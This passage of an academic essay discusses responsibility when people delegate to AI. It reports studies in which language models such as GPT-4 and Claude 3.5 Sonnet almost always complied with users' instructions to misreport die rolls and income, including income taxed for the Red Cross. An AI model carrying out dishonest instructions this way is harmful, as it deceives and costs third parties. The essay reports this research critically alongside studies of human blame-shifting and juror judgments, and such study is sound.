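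The dial is also a simple example of control over a general outcome. At a middle setting, the program changed randomly chosen rolls until all the rolls added up to a certain total. The participant determined that the program would overstate the total, but not which rolls it would misreport. Not choosing the rolls hardly reduces the participant's responsibility, because every way of reaching that total involved a lie. The case of the drone's commander is different, because the patrol might have ended without harming anyone.

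### Delegates who can refuse

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human delegate and a machine. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to the language model GPT-4 and to 975 people, whom they paid to follow them. When told to cheat as much as possible, only about 40% of the human delegates complied, while GPT-4 nearly always did. In further tests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

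A fourth study taxed earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machine delegates to declare slightly less of their income than human delegates, 82.9% against 85.0%. When told to declare nothing, 61% of machines and 26% of people obeyed, but 35% of each group still declared everything. Many of the other people cheated a little, while most of the machines that cheated declared nothing.

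The models are now old, so current ones may refuse more or less often. Warnings against dishonesty reduced cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A company could more easily apply a general reminder about fairness to every task, but this worked less well on the newer models. A company that provides such a system therefore shares control over whether users can cheat through it, even though it does not know which of them will try.

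The results also suggest that acting through a machine doesn't always reduce a person's control. In the die game, participants who told a human delegate to cheat got full cheating less than half the time, whereas a compliant machine almost always cheated fully. If control means that the outcome reliably follows the order, people have more control over an obedient machine than over a human delegate with a conscience.

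### Delegating to a person or a die

People may also delegate to avoid punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied this with groups of four people. The first player could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split, with nine points each for the first two players and one each for the others. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

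First players lost 4.27 points on average when they chose the unfair split themselves. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. The share of first players who delegated rose from 17% to 56% when punishment was possible.

In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. A die cannot be held responsible, but first players who used it lost 2.98 points when the result was unfair, compared with 4.64 when they chose the unfair split themselves. Using the die reduced their losses less than delegating to another person did. Delegating to an AI system might reduce losses more than using a die, since people are willing to blame AI, but Bartling and Fischbacher did not test this.

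These findings do not show that delegating makes people less responsible. First players lost only 0.56 points when the die roll produced the fair split, although they had made the same choice and taken the same risk as those who lost 2.98. Someone who accepts resultant moral luck could defend this difference, while someone who rejects it would say the punishers were unfair. The experiment cannot show which of them is right. Similarly, Blomberg could accept that people punish delegators lightly and still argue that someone who intends another person's wrongdoing is fully to blame for it.

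### When nobody may blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how jurors reassign blame from an AI system, which a court cannot hold at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI system, its user and the system itself. After learning that the system could not legally be at fault, they divided 100% among the other three.

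At first, 36% of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors gave the system some fault in at least one case. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the system an average blame rating of 74 when it chose the means. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the system without blaming anyone else less, Nguyen and colleagues had trained their jurors to apply legal tests of fault, and the cases were different. Jurors who saw more mental life in the AI systems they used were at most slightly more inclined to blame the system in the case.

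Three jurors who divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way at first show how differently people could reassign it:

| | Victim | Company | User | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should answer for its machine, it should take over all of the machine's fault, but it did so in only one of these divisions. In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had assigned fault to the system, some of that fault moved to the user or the victim. Some of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's share if the proportions stay the same. But in 27% of verdicts, the user or the victim received more fault than this would explain.

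This can leave victims with less compensation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that when a company and a user have both been careless, the victim should be able to claim the full amount owed from either one. This would help if jurors shift the machine's fault to a user with little money, but not if they shift it to the victim.

Carro and Lagnado say their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants held people responsible even when the machine had decided how to act. The results do suggest that the public seldom concludes that no human is to blame. But participants did not say whether the blame they gave humans was enough, and someone who rated the system 74 and Brown 50 might have thought it was not. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors could not have reported a gap, since the shares they assigned had to add up to 100%. To find out whether people see a gap,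 researchers would have to let them answer that nobody is responsible, and then ask whether somebody ought to be.

Even if almost everyone gave the same answer, they could all be mistaken about who is responsible. Philosophers who start from people's practices of holding each other responsible would take such agreement more seriously than those who think responsibility doesn't depend on these practices. But they too would need to decide which judgments to trust. For example, the only new information for the juror who raised the victim's share of the blame from 10% to 25% was that the machine could no longer be assigned any, which had no bearing on what the victim did.
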